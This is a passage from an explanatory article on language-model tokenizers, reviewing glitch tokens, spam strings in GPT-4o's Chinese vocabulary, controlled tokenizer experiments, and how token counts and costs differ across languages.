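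Models that reuse a vocabulary also inherit its faults. The string " ForCanBeConverted" failed in Qwen1.5, StableLM 2 and Llama 3, which all adopted cl100k, and OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the same entries. Anyone who finds such an entry in an open model can try it on a closed model with the same vocabulary.

Building a new tokenizer does not prevent the problem. StarCoder2 had 128 confirmed under-trained entries, and Land and Bartolo traced some of them using its public tokenizer-training data. Several long ones came from a single document that repeated placeholder Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. This can happen because BPE counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from.

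### Spam in GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 729*, Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, noticed that most of the longest Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer came from spam and pornography sites. *OpenAI's Chinese problem*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a count of more than 90 of the 100 longest. This count does not show that such phrases make up 90% of the language used to train the model, as the post claims. A long string becomes one token only if it recurs word for word an enormous number of times, and advertisements do that far more than ordinary sentences.

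In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six experts label all the tokens of more than two Chinese characters. The experts marked 773 as polluted, including 459 for online gambling and 219 for adult content. The paper is inconsistent about their share of the long Chinese tokens. Its abstract gives more than 23% for gambling and pornography, while its breakdown gives 46.6% for all the polluted tokens.

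Zhang and colleagues then asked models to repeat polluted and normal Chinese tokens exactly:

| Model | Normal tokens repeated | Polluted tokens repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 92.6% | 36.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo uses the older cl100k vocabulary, which has no polluted entries, and builds these phrases from shorter tokens. Its perfect score suggests that the dedicated entries cause the failures, not the subject matter. All the later models in the test reuse GPT-4o's vocabulary, as do GPT-5 and gpt-oss, so newer and more capable models still have the fault.

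Zhang and colleagues suggest that the phrases were common in pretraining but absent from the later stages of training. Their evidence is thin, only a news page in a public web corpus on which one gambling phrase appears 67 times. It is equally possible that OpenAI learned the vocabulary from raw web text and pretrained the model on a cleaner version. That would be an ordinary mismatch between vocabulary and corpus, within one company.

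The difference matters for their boldest estimate, that pages related to one Japanese actress make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese pretraining data. They infer this from her name's position in the vocabulary, since BPE adds more frequent strings earlier. That position reflects the corpus used to train the tokenizer, so it is uncertain evidence of what was in the model's pretraining data.

### An experiment with mismatched corpora

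Wegmann and colleagues tested more directly how a tokenizer's training corpus affects performance. They fitted tokenizers to PubMed, Wikipedia, Twitter and a mixture of sources that included Reddit, fiction, news and code. They pretrained a 110-million-parameter BERT model with each tokenizer, once on the mixture and once on a separate corpus of books and web pages. They then scored the models on two groups of English classification tasks. The first group depends on meaning, such as whether two questions mean the same thing, and includes versions with typos and dialect. The second depends on form, such as whether two texts have the same author.

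| Tokenizer fitted to | Pretrained on the mixture: meaning / form | Pretrained on books and web: meaning / form |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 76.1 / 63.0 | 76.6 / 62.8 |
| Wikipedia | 76.1 / 62.8 | 76.8 / 63.7 |
| Twitter | 76.2 / 63.4 | 77.8 / 63.0 |
| Mixture | 76.6 / 63.2 | 76.9 / 64.3 |

Wegmann and colleagues tested only one matched pair, a tokenizer fitted to the mixture and a model trained on that same mixture. It scored best on meaning, by 0.4 points, and second on form. Scores varied more among the models trained on books and web pages, by 1.2 points for meaning and 1.5 for form, but none of those models used a tokenizer fitted to books and web pages. Those results compare one mismatch with another, so they cannot show how much a mismatch hurts performance. They also trained only one model per tokenizer, so differences of about a point could easily be chance.

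Pretokenization rules made a much larger difference. With books and web pages, the meaning tasks averaged 68.3 without pretokenization and 77.1 with Llama 3's rules. Wegmann and colleagues also conclude that a mismatch calls for a larger vocabulary. They base this on scores of 77.5 with 64,000 entries and 76.9 with 32,000, which is a small gap for single runs.

Small differences are to be expected, because all four sources were mostly English and share the common words that Chung and Kim found to dominate English text. The experiment provides little evidence about vocabularies that leave out the new corpus's language altogether, or about models that generate text. It used BERT only for classification, and the harm from an under-trained token is most visible when a model has to generate it.

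## How much does the choice of tokenizer change what a model can do?

Comparing published models cannot show how much the tokenizer matters, because models with different tokenizers almost always differ in other ways too. Altıntaş and colleagues give Qwen3 and Llama 3 as an example. Alibaba and Meta trained them on different text, for different lengths of time and with different architectures, and any of these differences could explain a gap between their scores.

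Models with the same tokenizer can differ widely in what they can do. Altıntaş and colleagues wrote a set of easy questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, such as completing "The capital of France is", and added some arithmetic and science. OpenAI's original GPT-2 answered 42% of them correctly. A model they trained with GPT-2's tokenizer, but on newer text in all five languages, answered 84%. On the English questions alone, the figures were 62% and 95%.

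Other published models differ in more than their tokenizers. Google trained the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many as were used for each model in *TokSuite*, and Alibaba used distillation for its smaller Qwen3 models. Google trained mBERT on a task other than predicting the next token, and it scored close to chance on the questions.

### What a controlled comparison can hold fixed

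The alternative is to train several models that differ only in their tokenizers. In *TokSuite*, every model used the architecture of Meta's Llama 3.2, with about one billion parameters outside the embedding tables. Each trained for 100,000 steps with the same settings and saw documents in the same order. The models' starting weights also matched. Altıntaş and colleagues merged the fourteen vocabularies into one list and gave each string a single random starting vector, so any two models whose tokenizers had a token for "dog" began training with the same vector for it.

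Models with different tokenizers cannot be trained on equal amounts of both tokens and text, because tokenizers differ in how many tokens they produce from the same text. Altıntaş and colleagues kept the number of tokens equal, training each model on about 100 billion. That came to 100 gigabytes of text for the model with the tokenizer from ByT5, a Google model that reads single bytes, and 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer.

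Under a fixed text budget, every model trains on the same documents. The byte model would need 471 billion tokens to cover what Gemma 2's tokenizer encodes in 100 billion, and so almost five times as many training steps. Altıntaş and colleagues considered this a worse distortion than that of a fixed token budget, because training length strongly affects performance and some models would be over-trained or under-trained compared with others. They also point out that compact encoding is one of the things developers want from a tokenizer, and a comparison under a fixed token budget includes that benefit.

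Which budget is fairer depends on whether the developer is short of computing or text. A company with limited computing and plenty of text will care about the result for a fixed number of tokens. Someone training a model for a language with little written material will care more about the result for a fixed amount of text, because they can repeat or extend the training more easily than find new documents.

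The models differ in size under both budgets. The input and output tables for Gemma 2's vocabulary add about a billion parameters, which doubles the size of the model, while those for ByT5's 259 entries add about one million. Training took three to five days on eight H100 chips, depending on the size of these tables.

### Twenty-four tokenizers fitted to their data

In an earlier experiment of this kind, *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training*, Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2023) trained 24 new tokenizers rather than reusing existing ones. Half were trained on English alone and half on English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. Each half combined four vocabulary sizes (33,000, 50,000, 82,000 and 100,000 entries) with three training methods (BPE in Google's SentencePiece library, BPE in Hugging Face's library, and Unigram in SentencePiece). They then trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model with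 each tokenizer on 52.6 billion tokens, using a pretraining corpus with the same mixture of sources as the tokenizer's training data.

They added two models with GPT-2's tokenizer, one trained on the English corpus and one on the five-language corpus. Only these two are relevant to tokenizer reuse, since the other 24 vocabularies were designed to fit their data. The 26 models took about 59,000 GPU hours in total.

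On English tasks, the average accuracy of the thirteen models ranged from 48.7% to 50.8%. The model with GPT-2's tokenizer came second with 50.4%, while the other twelve used tokenizers that Ali and colleagues had fitted to the corpus. Reusing GPT-2's tokenizer therefore caused no measurable loss of accuracy in English.

The English-centred tokenizer did worse on the five-language corpus, where it had the lowest score of the thirteen, 39.4%. The fitted tokenizers scored between 40.2% and 41.4%. Ali and colleagues call the effect of English-centred tokenizers on multilingual models severe, which is a strong word for an average deficit of one to two points.

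They base their case for a large effect more on individual tasks. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, ranged from 50% with the worst tokenizer to 59% with the best. It ranged from 37% to 49% on a French test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 15% to 43% on sorting German news articles by topic.

Chance alone can produce a large gap between the best and worst of many runs, and Ali and colleagues trained only one model per tokenizer, without repeating any run from different random starting weights. If chance moved a model's score with a standard deviation of one point, the best and worst of thirteen identical models would differ by about 3.3 points on average. With a standard deviation of 2.7 points, they would differ by nine, the whole gap on ARC-Easy. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 28-point gap on German news, but it is unknown how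 much of the smaller gaps comes from the tokenizers.

The same doubt applies to their advice on vocabulary size, which is to use about 33,000 entries for English and up to three times as many for the five languages. The English averages were 49.6% at 33,000 entries, 49.9% at 50,000, 49.1% at 82,000 and 49.7% at 100,000, with no trend. The multilingual average rose by half a point from the smallest vocabulary to the largest.

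Their figures for training compute are firmer, because they come from counting tokens and operations and do not depend on random starting weights. The compute per word is the compute per token multiplied by the number of tokens per word. A larger vocabulary raises the first number but lowers the second. The extreme case was German documents, where the least efficient English tokenizer required 68% more compute per word than the most efficient multilingual one. Across the four languages other than English, GPT-2's tokenizer required about 45% more than the most efficient multilingual tokenizer.

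These percentages assume that a developer trains on a fixed set of documents. In the experiment, every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the model with GPT-2's tokenizer did not use more computing. It trained on fewer words, which may explain part of its lower score.

### Fourteen existing tokenizers on unaltered text

*TokSuite* uses vocabularies that developers borrow, ranging from GPT-2's 50,257 entries to roughly 256,000 each for Gemma 2 and XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta. As a check, Altıntaş and colleagues first ran ordinary benchmarks, including ARC; HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage; PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning; and XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another.

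Models with larger vocabularies tended to score better, including those using the tokenizers of Aya, XGLM, mBERT, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. The models using TokenMonster and Mistral's Tekken scored slightly lower. Larger vocabularies also encode text in fewer tokens, so the models using them had trained on more text, between 446 and 477 gigabytes compared with 216 for TokenMonster. The amount of text does not fully explain the differences in score, because Tekken's model had trained on 437 gigabytes and still scored lower.

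On harder multilingual tests of reading comprehension and regional knowledge, all the models scored barely above chance, so the experiment cannot show how the tokenizer affects demanding tasks at this model size and amount of training. Altıntaş and colleagues similarly left code and harder mathematics out of their own benchmark because models performed too erratically on them.

They also report that all fourteen models reached similar bits per byte, and take this as a sign that the models are about equally well trained. This is weak evidence, because they describe the measure as the loss divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which differs from the usual definition of bits per byte.

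### Fourteen existing tokenizers on altered text

The main experiment measures robustness, or how well a model's accuracy holds up when a question's wording or spelling changes but its meaning does not. The benchmark starts with 40 multiple-choice questions in each of the five languages and about 60 in arithmetic and science. Native speakers altered these in ways real users might, producing nearly 5,000 items in all. They replaced Turkish "ş" with "s", as someone with an English keyboard would. They also added optional vowel marks to Farsi, wrote Chinese in Latin letters, swapped Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones, and introduced typing errors and decorative Unicode letters.

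Small changes to the input can affect a model's answers or how its tokenizer splits words. When "week" was changed to "weak" in the question about how many days a week has, six of the fourteen models no longer answered correctly. In Turkish, one misplaced space in the phrase for "day count" made Llama 3.2's tokenizer split it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", which no longer correspond to the two words.

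A model answers by assigning a probability to each option, and the test picks the option with the highest log probability per byte. For each kind of alteration, Altıntaş and colleagues compute the relative drop in accuracy:

drop = (accuracy on unaltered text − accuracy on altered text) ÷ accuracy on unaltered text

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 0.25. They averaged the drops over eleven groups of alterations:

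| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Training text (GB) | Accuracy, unaltered | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 438 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Comma | 64,000 | 279 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 446 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 467 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 264 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
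| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 287 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 471 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 | 151,646 | 411 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 452 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Aya | 255,029 | 468 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 437 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

TokenMonster has the smallest drop, although its vocabulary is one of the smallest and comes from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues speculate that this is because it encodes words more consistently. Most tokenizers have separate entries for "hello" with and without a leading space, and often for "Hello" too. TokenMonster limits the number of ways it can encode a word, so a change in spacing or capitals alters the model's input less. They cannot test this explanation with these models, because the fourteen tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, algorithm, normalization, splitting rules and training corpus all at once.

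TokenMonster's model was the least accurate of the fourteen on unaltered questions, which complicates this result. Multiplying its accuracy on those questions (0.76) by the share it kept after they were altered (0.83) gives about 0.63 for altered text. The same calculation gives 0.63 for GPT-2's tokenizer, 0.65 for Qwen3's and 0.67 for XGLM's, and all fourteen fall between 0.62 and 0.67. These estimates are rough because the two averages weight the questions differently, but they suggest that TokenMonster's model kept a high share of its accuracy because it started lower, not because it answered more altered questions correctly than the others.

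Altıntaş and colleagues tried a method on the Gemma 2 version that has the same weakness, but more severely. It converts a model's token probabilities into exact probabilities for bytes. This cut the average drop from 0.26 to 0.17, level with TokenMonster, but accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 0.86 to 0.65, so judging by the drop alone would make the method look much better than it is.

XGLM's good average comes from its tokenizer's NFKC normalization, which turns most decorative Unicode letters into plain ones before the model receives them. Decorative letters caused the largest drop of any alteration, 0.53 on average, but only 0.11 for XGLM. Excluding decorative letters, XGLM's average drop is 0.23, slightly worse than the overall mean of 0.21. The normalization also means that a model with this tokenizer cannot write such characters.

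In other groups of questions, the differences between tokenizers were small compared with the drop they all showed. Vowel and tone marks in Farsi and Chinese caused an average drop of 0.44, and at least 0.33 for every tokenizer. Typing errors and similar noise caused a larger drop in the other languages (0.21) than in English (0.15). Tokenizers differed most on scientific notation, where the drop ranged from 0.10 for TokenMonster to 0.43 for Tekken, but this is one of the smallest groups, so a few answers can change its results substantially.

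### Model size, training and chance

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than a model's size, training time or data. To test size, they trained models with Llama 3.2's tokenizer at 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters. Accuracy on unaltered questions rose from 0.78 to 0.87 and then 0.93, while the average drop on altered questions was 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22.

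They describe these drops as similar, and most groups of alterations look much the same at all three sizes. For typing errors in English, however, the drop is 0.20 at the smallest size and 0.09 at the largest. A fall of 0.04 in the average is also not small for this experiment, since all the tokenizers except TokenMonster lie between 0.22 and 0.27.

Tests of published models are further evidence against the conclusion. Alibaba's eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an average drop of 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the *TokSuite* model with the same tokenizer. Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had an average drop of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for its *TokSuite* counterpart. The published models are larger and were trained for far longer on different text, so it is unclear which of these differences helped. But Qwen3's improvement of 0.15 is larger than the 0.10 gap between the best and worst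 of the fourteen tokenizers, so better training can apparently make up for more than a change of tokenizer would. Decorative letters are a partial exception, since they still caused an average drop of 0.46 in the published models.

To check the choice of budget, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on the same text, namely the documents that the Llama 3.2 version had used:

| Tokenizer | Same tokens: accuracy / drop | Same text: accuracy / drop | Tokens for the same text |
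|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.87 / 0.26 | 0.87 / 0.23 | 104.9 billion |
| Comma | 0.84 / 0.22 | 0.86 / 0.24 | 169.8 billion |
| Gemma 2 | 0.86 / 0.26 | 0.81 / 0.24 | 100.2 billion |
| Qwen3 | 0.88 / 0.26 | 0.81 / 0.25 | 114.9 billion |

The average drop was about the same under both budgets, which supports their view that robustness does not depend much on the amount of text. But the check leaves out TokenMonster and ByT5, the two tokenizers whose models had trained on the least text and should be most affected by the budget.

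Accuracy on unaltered questions was less stable. The Qwen3 version trained on more tokens and more text the second time, but its score fell by seven points, from first of the four to joint last. Altıntaş and colleagues mention that the order of the batches changed slightly. If such a small change can move a score by seven points, then most of the differences in unaltered accuracy among the fourteen models, which span twelve points, could be due to chance. Each language has only 40 unaltered questions, so one answer changes that language's score by 2.5 points.

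To measure more directly how chance affects robustness, they trained two more models with Llama 3.2's tokenizer from different seeds. The three models' average drops were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, a range that includes nine of the fourteen tokenizers. TokenMonster is clearly outside it, and the four tokenizers at 0.22 are just outside. Most of the differences are significant in their statistical tests, but those tests only resample or compare results on the test questions. From these tests we can conclude that a difference would probably hold on a new set of similar questions, but not that it would hold if the models were trained again.

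Other controlled experiments have had the same problem with ordinary benchmark scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared the grammar, mathematics and programming scores of models that shared one network and the same training documents but used 85 different tokenizers. Scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as between repeated runs, where a ratio of 1 would mean that the tokenizer had no visible effect. If these are ratios of standard deviations, the tokenizer accounts for about 30% of the variance in scores at 1.2 and about 80% at 2.4. Schaeffer and Koyejo also cite a 2026 experiment by Land, who used twenty seeds and still found the task scores too noisy to separate most methods.

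The effect of tokenizer choice is easier to distinguish from chance in a model's loss than in its task scores. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, compared 54 tokenizers and found that loss in bits per byte varied more between tokenizers than between seeds in all 31 languages they trained on. However, a measurable difference in loss may not produce a measurable difference in task scores, because the two are only weakly linked across tokenizers.

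### The effect of one vocabulary entry

Comparisons of whole tokenizers cannot show what a single entry does, because thousands of entries change at once. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, asked how much a model's ability to predict a string, such as "hello", depends on whether the string has its own token. For each string, the effect they want is

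effect = (average log probability of the string if it has a token) − (average log probability if it does not)

Each model can provide only one of the two terms, because its tokenizer either has the token or lacks it. Comparing "hello" with a rare word that has no token would not help, because common words are easier to predict regardless of how they are tokenized.

BPE adds merges in a fixed order, so if the developer stopped at 32,000 entries, running the algorithm further shows which strings would have come next. The last string added and the first left out are almost equally frequent in the tokenizer's training corpus, so they differ mainly in whether they have a token. Lesci and colleagues therefore compared how well a model predicted strings just before and just after the cutoff. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and use it, for example, to compare students who barely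 passed an exam with students who barely failed.

In theory, a perfect model would give a string the same probability however the tokenizer split it, so the choice of tokenizer would have no effect. An untrained model gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of size V, so it assigns a string probability 1/V if the string is one token and 1/V² if it is two. These log probabilities differ by ln V, or 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

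Trained models fell in between. In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, the effect reached 2.51 nats with WordPiece and 2.88 with BPE, which means that having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable under BPE. At 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, which made the string about 2.7 times as probable. Lesci and colleagues also report that the effect grows during training, so more training on the same text would not necessarily remove it. This growth implies that the effect must first fall well below its untrained value.

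An effect of this size could influence which words a model chooses when it writes. If two words fit a sentence equally well but only one had its own token, a model with a bias of 1 nat would favour the single-token word by about 2.7 to 1. The effect was smaller at 850 million parameters, which suggests that the much larger models many developers train have a weaker bias, but the comparison does not show how much weaker.

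The estimate is an average over strings near the cutoff, which are fairly rare because BPE adds the most frequent pairs first. A borrowed vocabulary can also lack strings that are very common in the new corpus, such as "return" in program code. The penalty for lacking such a word might be small, because the model sees its pieces together often enough to learn the sequence well, or it might be larger, because the word matters more. The experiment cannot show which is true. For very rare words, Chung and Kim found that a larger vocabulary raised the loss, so having a token seems to help only if the model sees it often enough.

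### What a standard vocabulary gives up

The comparisons so far have mostly involved tokenizers whose tokens cannot cross word boundaries. A developer who reuses a standard vocabulary also accepts this limit. In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) measured the possible gains from removing it.

Their method trains the tokenizer in two stages. In the first, ordinary BPE learns words and parts of words, and pretokenization prevents merges across spaces. Once the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, the second stage continues merging without that restriction, so common sequences of words can become single tokens. In the main experiment, the switch came at 180,000 entries out of 200,000, so only the last tenth of the vocabulary could contain tokens that span several words.

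"SuperBPE: Space Travel for Language Models" compares two eight-billion-parameter models, one using ordinary BPE and the other SuperBPE, with the same vocabulary size and the same amount of training computation, equivalent to about 330 billion tokens. The SuperBPE model did better on 25 of 30 tasks. It scored 33.7 on a multiple-choice version of HellaSwag, compared with 29.7 for the BPE model, and 9.0 on identifying the language of a text, compared with 8.8. It also needed 27% less computation to process text after training.

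The computing savings are more dependable than the accuracy gain because they follow mainly from token counts, which do not vary between training runs. The accuracy gain comes from comparing two models, without repeated runs to show how much of it is chance. The advantage on 25 of 30 tasks is weaker evidence than it would be if the results were independent, because one unusually good or bad training run would affect many tasks together.

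Matching the amount of computing also helped SuperBPE by letting it train on more text, an advantage unrelated to how well its tokens suit the model. If the whole 27% saving comes from shorter encodings, the same number of training tokens covers about 37% more text. The comparison is fair for a developer with a fixed computing budget, who would get the same benefit, but it doesn't show how the two models would compare if both had trained on the same documents.

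Other developers may not see the same gain in accuracy, since Arcee's small test models for Trinity Large encoded text in fewer tokens but did not improve correspondingly.

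## How does tokenizer choice affect multilingual text?

In OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o*, the 2024 post that announced the model, the company printed one short greeting in 20 languages. It counted the tokens in each version with GPT-4o's new tokenizer and with the previous one. Five of the languages are Indian:

| Language | Previous tokenizer | GPT-4o's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 159 | 45 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 |
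| Tamil | 116 | 35 |
| Marathi | 96 | 33 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |

All five versions mean the same thing, but the previous tokenizer used 69 more tokens for the Telugu version than for the Hindi one. The new vocabulary cut every count by about two thirds or more and narrowed the differences between languages. The gap with English can be much wider. In an example from the 2023 Tom's Hardware article *AI Fees Up to 15x Cheaper for English Than Other Languages*, a sentence that took 17 tokens in English cost about 11 times as much in Burmese.

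### Why the counts differ

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa et al., 2023) used FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences with human translations into 200 languages. It defined a language's premium as the number of tokens in its sentences divided by the number in the same sentences in English. With the cl100k tokenizer, the premium was 1.5 for Portuguese, 1.6 for French, 3.0 for Arabic and 15 for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

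Shan needs more tokens than English partly because of the way computers store text. One Shan word for "you" has a consonant and three marks, each stored as three bytes, so it takes 12 bytes, while the English word takes three. Over all the sentences, Shan takes 3.9 times as many bytes as English. The remaining factor of about 3.8 in the token count comes from cl100k's vocabulary, which compresses English far better. It has a single token for "you" but needs nine for the Shan word.

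A vocabulary built for one language does not necessarily suit related languages. The tokenizer of CamemBERT, a French model, used 1.2 times as many tokens for English as for French, and 1.6 times as many for Catalan, which is much closer to French than English is. Petrov and colleagues attribute such results to the large amount of English in documents written in other languages.

More training data for the neglected languages would remove only part of the gap in token counts. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained BPE tokenizers on parallel text, with one language for each script. The number of tokens per sentence still differed between scripts, even with a vocabulary of 50,000 entries.

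They also showed that the extra tokens could make a model less useful. At the time, ChatGPT could process only 4,096 tokens at once, and its results in most languages improved when the prompt included worked examples. In a test of news summarization, most of the Telugu and Amharic prompts had no room for even one example.

### Token counts in 2026

Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap for some languages. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted tokens in 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations. These are some of the premiums:

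| Language | Tekken | Gemma 3 | o200k | DeepSeek | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.40 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| Hindi | 1.84 | 1.34 | 1.61 | 2.90 | 4.56 | 2.63 |
| Arabic | 1.30 | 1.52 | 1.43 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.73 |
| Wolof | 1.73 | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| Khmer | 14.32 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 6.46 | 6.27 | 8.50 |

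The choice of a borrowed tokenizer therefore matters a lot for some languages and little for others. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) puts the premium for Hindi, Bangla and Urdu at three to five, but in Serval's counts Hindi ranges from 1.34 with Gemma 3's tokenizer to 4.56 with Qwen3's. Tekken has the lowest premiums for French and Arabic and by far the highest for Khmer. The Apertus team chose Tekken partly because its token counts were more even than Gemma 2's over 55 languages, but a summary over many languages can obscure a very high premium for one of them, such as Khmer.

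The French translations take more tokens than the English originals partly because they are longer. They have 1.18 times as many characters, and Tekken uses 1.11 times as many tokens per character for French as for English. Multiplying the two gives 1.31 times as many tokens overall. With Llama 3's tokenizer, the tokens-per-character ratio is 1.33.

A tokenizer can have a low premium and still produce many tokens. The tokenizer of Anthropic's recent Claude models has a French premium of 1.45, lower than Llama 3's, but it splits every language more finely. It produced 84,000 tokens for the English sentences, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the other tokenizers.

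Tiered pricing can widen the cost difference between languages. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro when a prompt has up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 when it is longer. Serval simulated an agent that resends its whole history at each turn and adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens. The French version passed the limit at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. Between those turns, each French request cost 2.8 times as much as the English one, because it had 1.41 times as many tokens at twice the price per token. The simulation does not include caching, which lowers the price of repeated text.

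The largest remaining premiums are for scripts that few websites use. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured premiums for 20 African languages with current tokenizers. With o200k, the premium was 1.35 for Hausa, 7.36 for Amharic and 8.92 for Bambara in the N'Ko script. With Gemma 4's tokenizer, it was 2.47 for Amharic but still 8.73 for N'Ko.

Somide's premium compares tokens per word, whereas Serval compares total tokens. Somide's measure therefore overstates how many more tokens a language needs than English if that language uses fewer words for the same sentence, and understates it if the language uses more. For Wolof on o200k, Somide gives 1.52 and Serval 1.62, though on different sentences. Word counts don't affect the comparison between tokenizers for Amharic, because they cancel out when one premium is divided by the other.

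When vocabulary size is fixed, encoding some languages in fewer tokens also means encoding others in more. Serval built a tokenizer for French and English with as many entries as Tekken. On a final test, it used 11.5% fewer tokens than Tekken for French and 3.7% fewer for English. On the news sentences, however, it used 30% more for Spanish and 38% more for German. He measured only token counts, so his results do not show whether a model trained with this tokenizer would be better at French.

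### Fifty-four tokenizers in 31 languages

Meister and colleagues measured the effect on the models themselves by training 123 models with 54 tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. They used two existing tokenizers, Tekken and Llama 3's, and built the other 52, varying the algorithm, the splitting rules, the character encoding and the languages in the tokenizer-training corpus.

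In the main comparison, each model had 1.27 billion parameters and trained on 9.2 billion tokens drawn from the same 25 gigabytes of text. About 37% of that text was English and 33% came from 30 other languages, with mathematics and code making up the rest. Russian made up 18% of the text, while Tamil, Bengali and Catalan each made up 0.1% or less. Meister and colleagues measured BPB for each language on FLORES+, a collection of parallel texts.

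For a single language, the standard deviation of BPB across seeds was about 0.0023. Across tokenizers, it was larger in every language and reached 0.062 for Chinese.

No tokenizer was best for every language, and 16 of the 54 ranked first for at least one. The average rank correlation between languages (Kendall's tau) was 0.418, which means that two tokenizers ranked in the same order in two languages about 71% of the time on average. Some of the 16 probably came first by chance, since most tokenizers had only one run and the leading scores were close in languages with plenty of text. One tokenizer can still be a reasonable compromise, as the one with the best average over the 31 languages ranked 11th or better for each of the ten languages with the least text.

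BPB tended to depend more on the tokenizer for languages with less training text. The rank correlation between a language's share of the pretraining corpus and the spread of its BPB across the tokenizers was −0.52. It was −0.69 without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which do not put spaces between words.

This does not prove that a shortage of text causes the sensitivity. Languages with little text also varied more between seeds, which accounts for some of the pattern. Many of these languages use non-Latin scripts, and among the 31 languages, script alone predicted the spread better than the share of text did. Meister and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate the effect of script from that of the amount of text.

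Accuracy on a grammar test also varied more across tokenizers than across seeds in 21 of 24 languages. But on the *TokSuite* questions, average accuracy had almost no correlation with BPB (−0.02), and only the English scores were well above chance.

### Bits per sentence

Comparing BPB between languages raises a further difficulty, because the same content takes a different number of bytes in each. In FLORES+, an average sentence has 124 bytes in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali. Suppose that a model needs 100 bits to predict the sentence in each language:

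| Language | Bytes per sentence | Bits per sentence | BPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 124 | 100 | 0.81 |
| German | 159 | 100 | 0.63 |
| Bengali | 356 | 100 | 0.28 |

The model predicts the sentence equally well in all three, but its BPB makes it look almost three times better at Bengali than at Chinese. Bits per sentence avoids this by dividing the total loss by the number of sentences in a parallel text:

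bits per sentence = total loss in bits ÷ number of sentences = BPB × average bytes per sentence

Within one language, BPB and bits per sentence always rank tokenizers the same way, because the number of bytes per sentence does not depend on the tokenizer. They can rank languages differently by difficulty or by sensitivity to tokenizer choice. Chinese had the widest spread across the 54 tokenizers in BPB, but Bengali and Tamil had wider spreads in bits per sentence. The correlation with the amount of training text barely changed, from −0.52 in BPB to −0.54 in bits per sentence.

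Yang, Wilcox and Arnett (2026), in *Apples to Apples?*, compared the two measures using 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training text was parallel, so every language had the same content. Languages that needed more bytes for that content tended to have lower BPB (rank correlation −0.94), and those that needed more tokens tended to have lower per-token loss (−0.93). Loss per sentence was not significantly related to either count.

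They then compared results in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian for BLOOM, whose training mixture is public. Chinese had the second-largest share of BLOOM's training data but came last by BPB. Russian had very little but came first by per-token loss, because the tokenizer broke it into many small pieces, some of them easy to predict. Only loss per sentence ranked the languages by their share of the training data. That ranking is a reasonable but uncertain standard, since it assumes that the model is better at the languages it saw more of.

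Bits per sentence depends on the translation, because a translator can add or drop information. Some languages may also need more bits than others to express the same content, however good the model is. Yang and colleagues checked the effect of translation with two independent German translations of the same English text, and English had the lower loss against both. The ranking became stable only with about 500 sentences. They tested only one language pair, and many languages have no reliable parallel text.

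### Leaving languages out of the tokenizer's corpus

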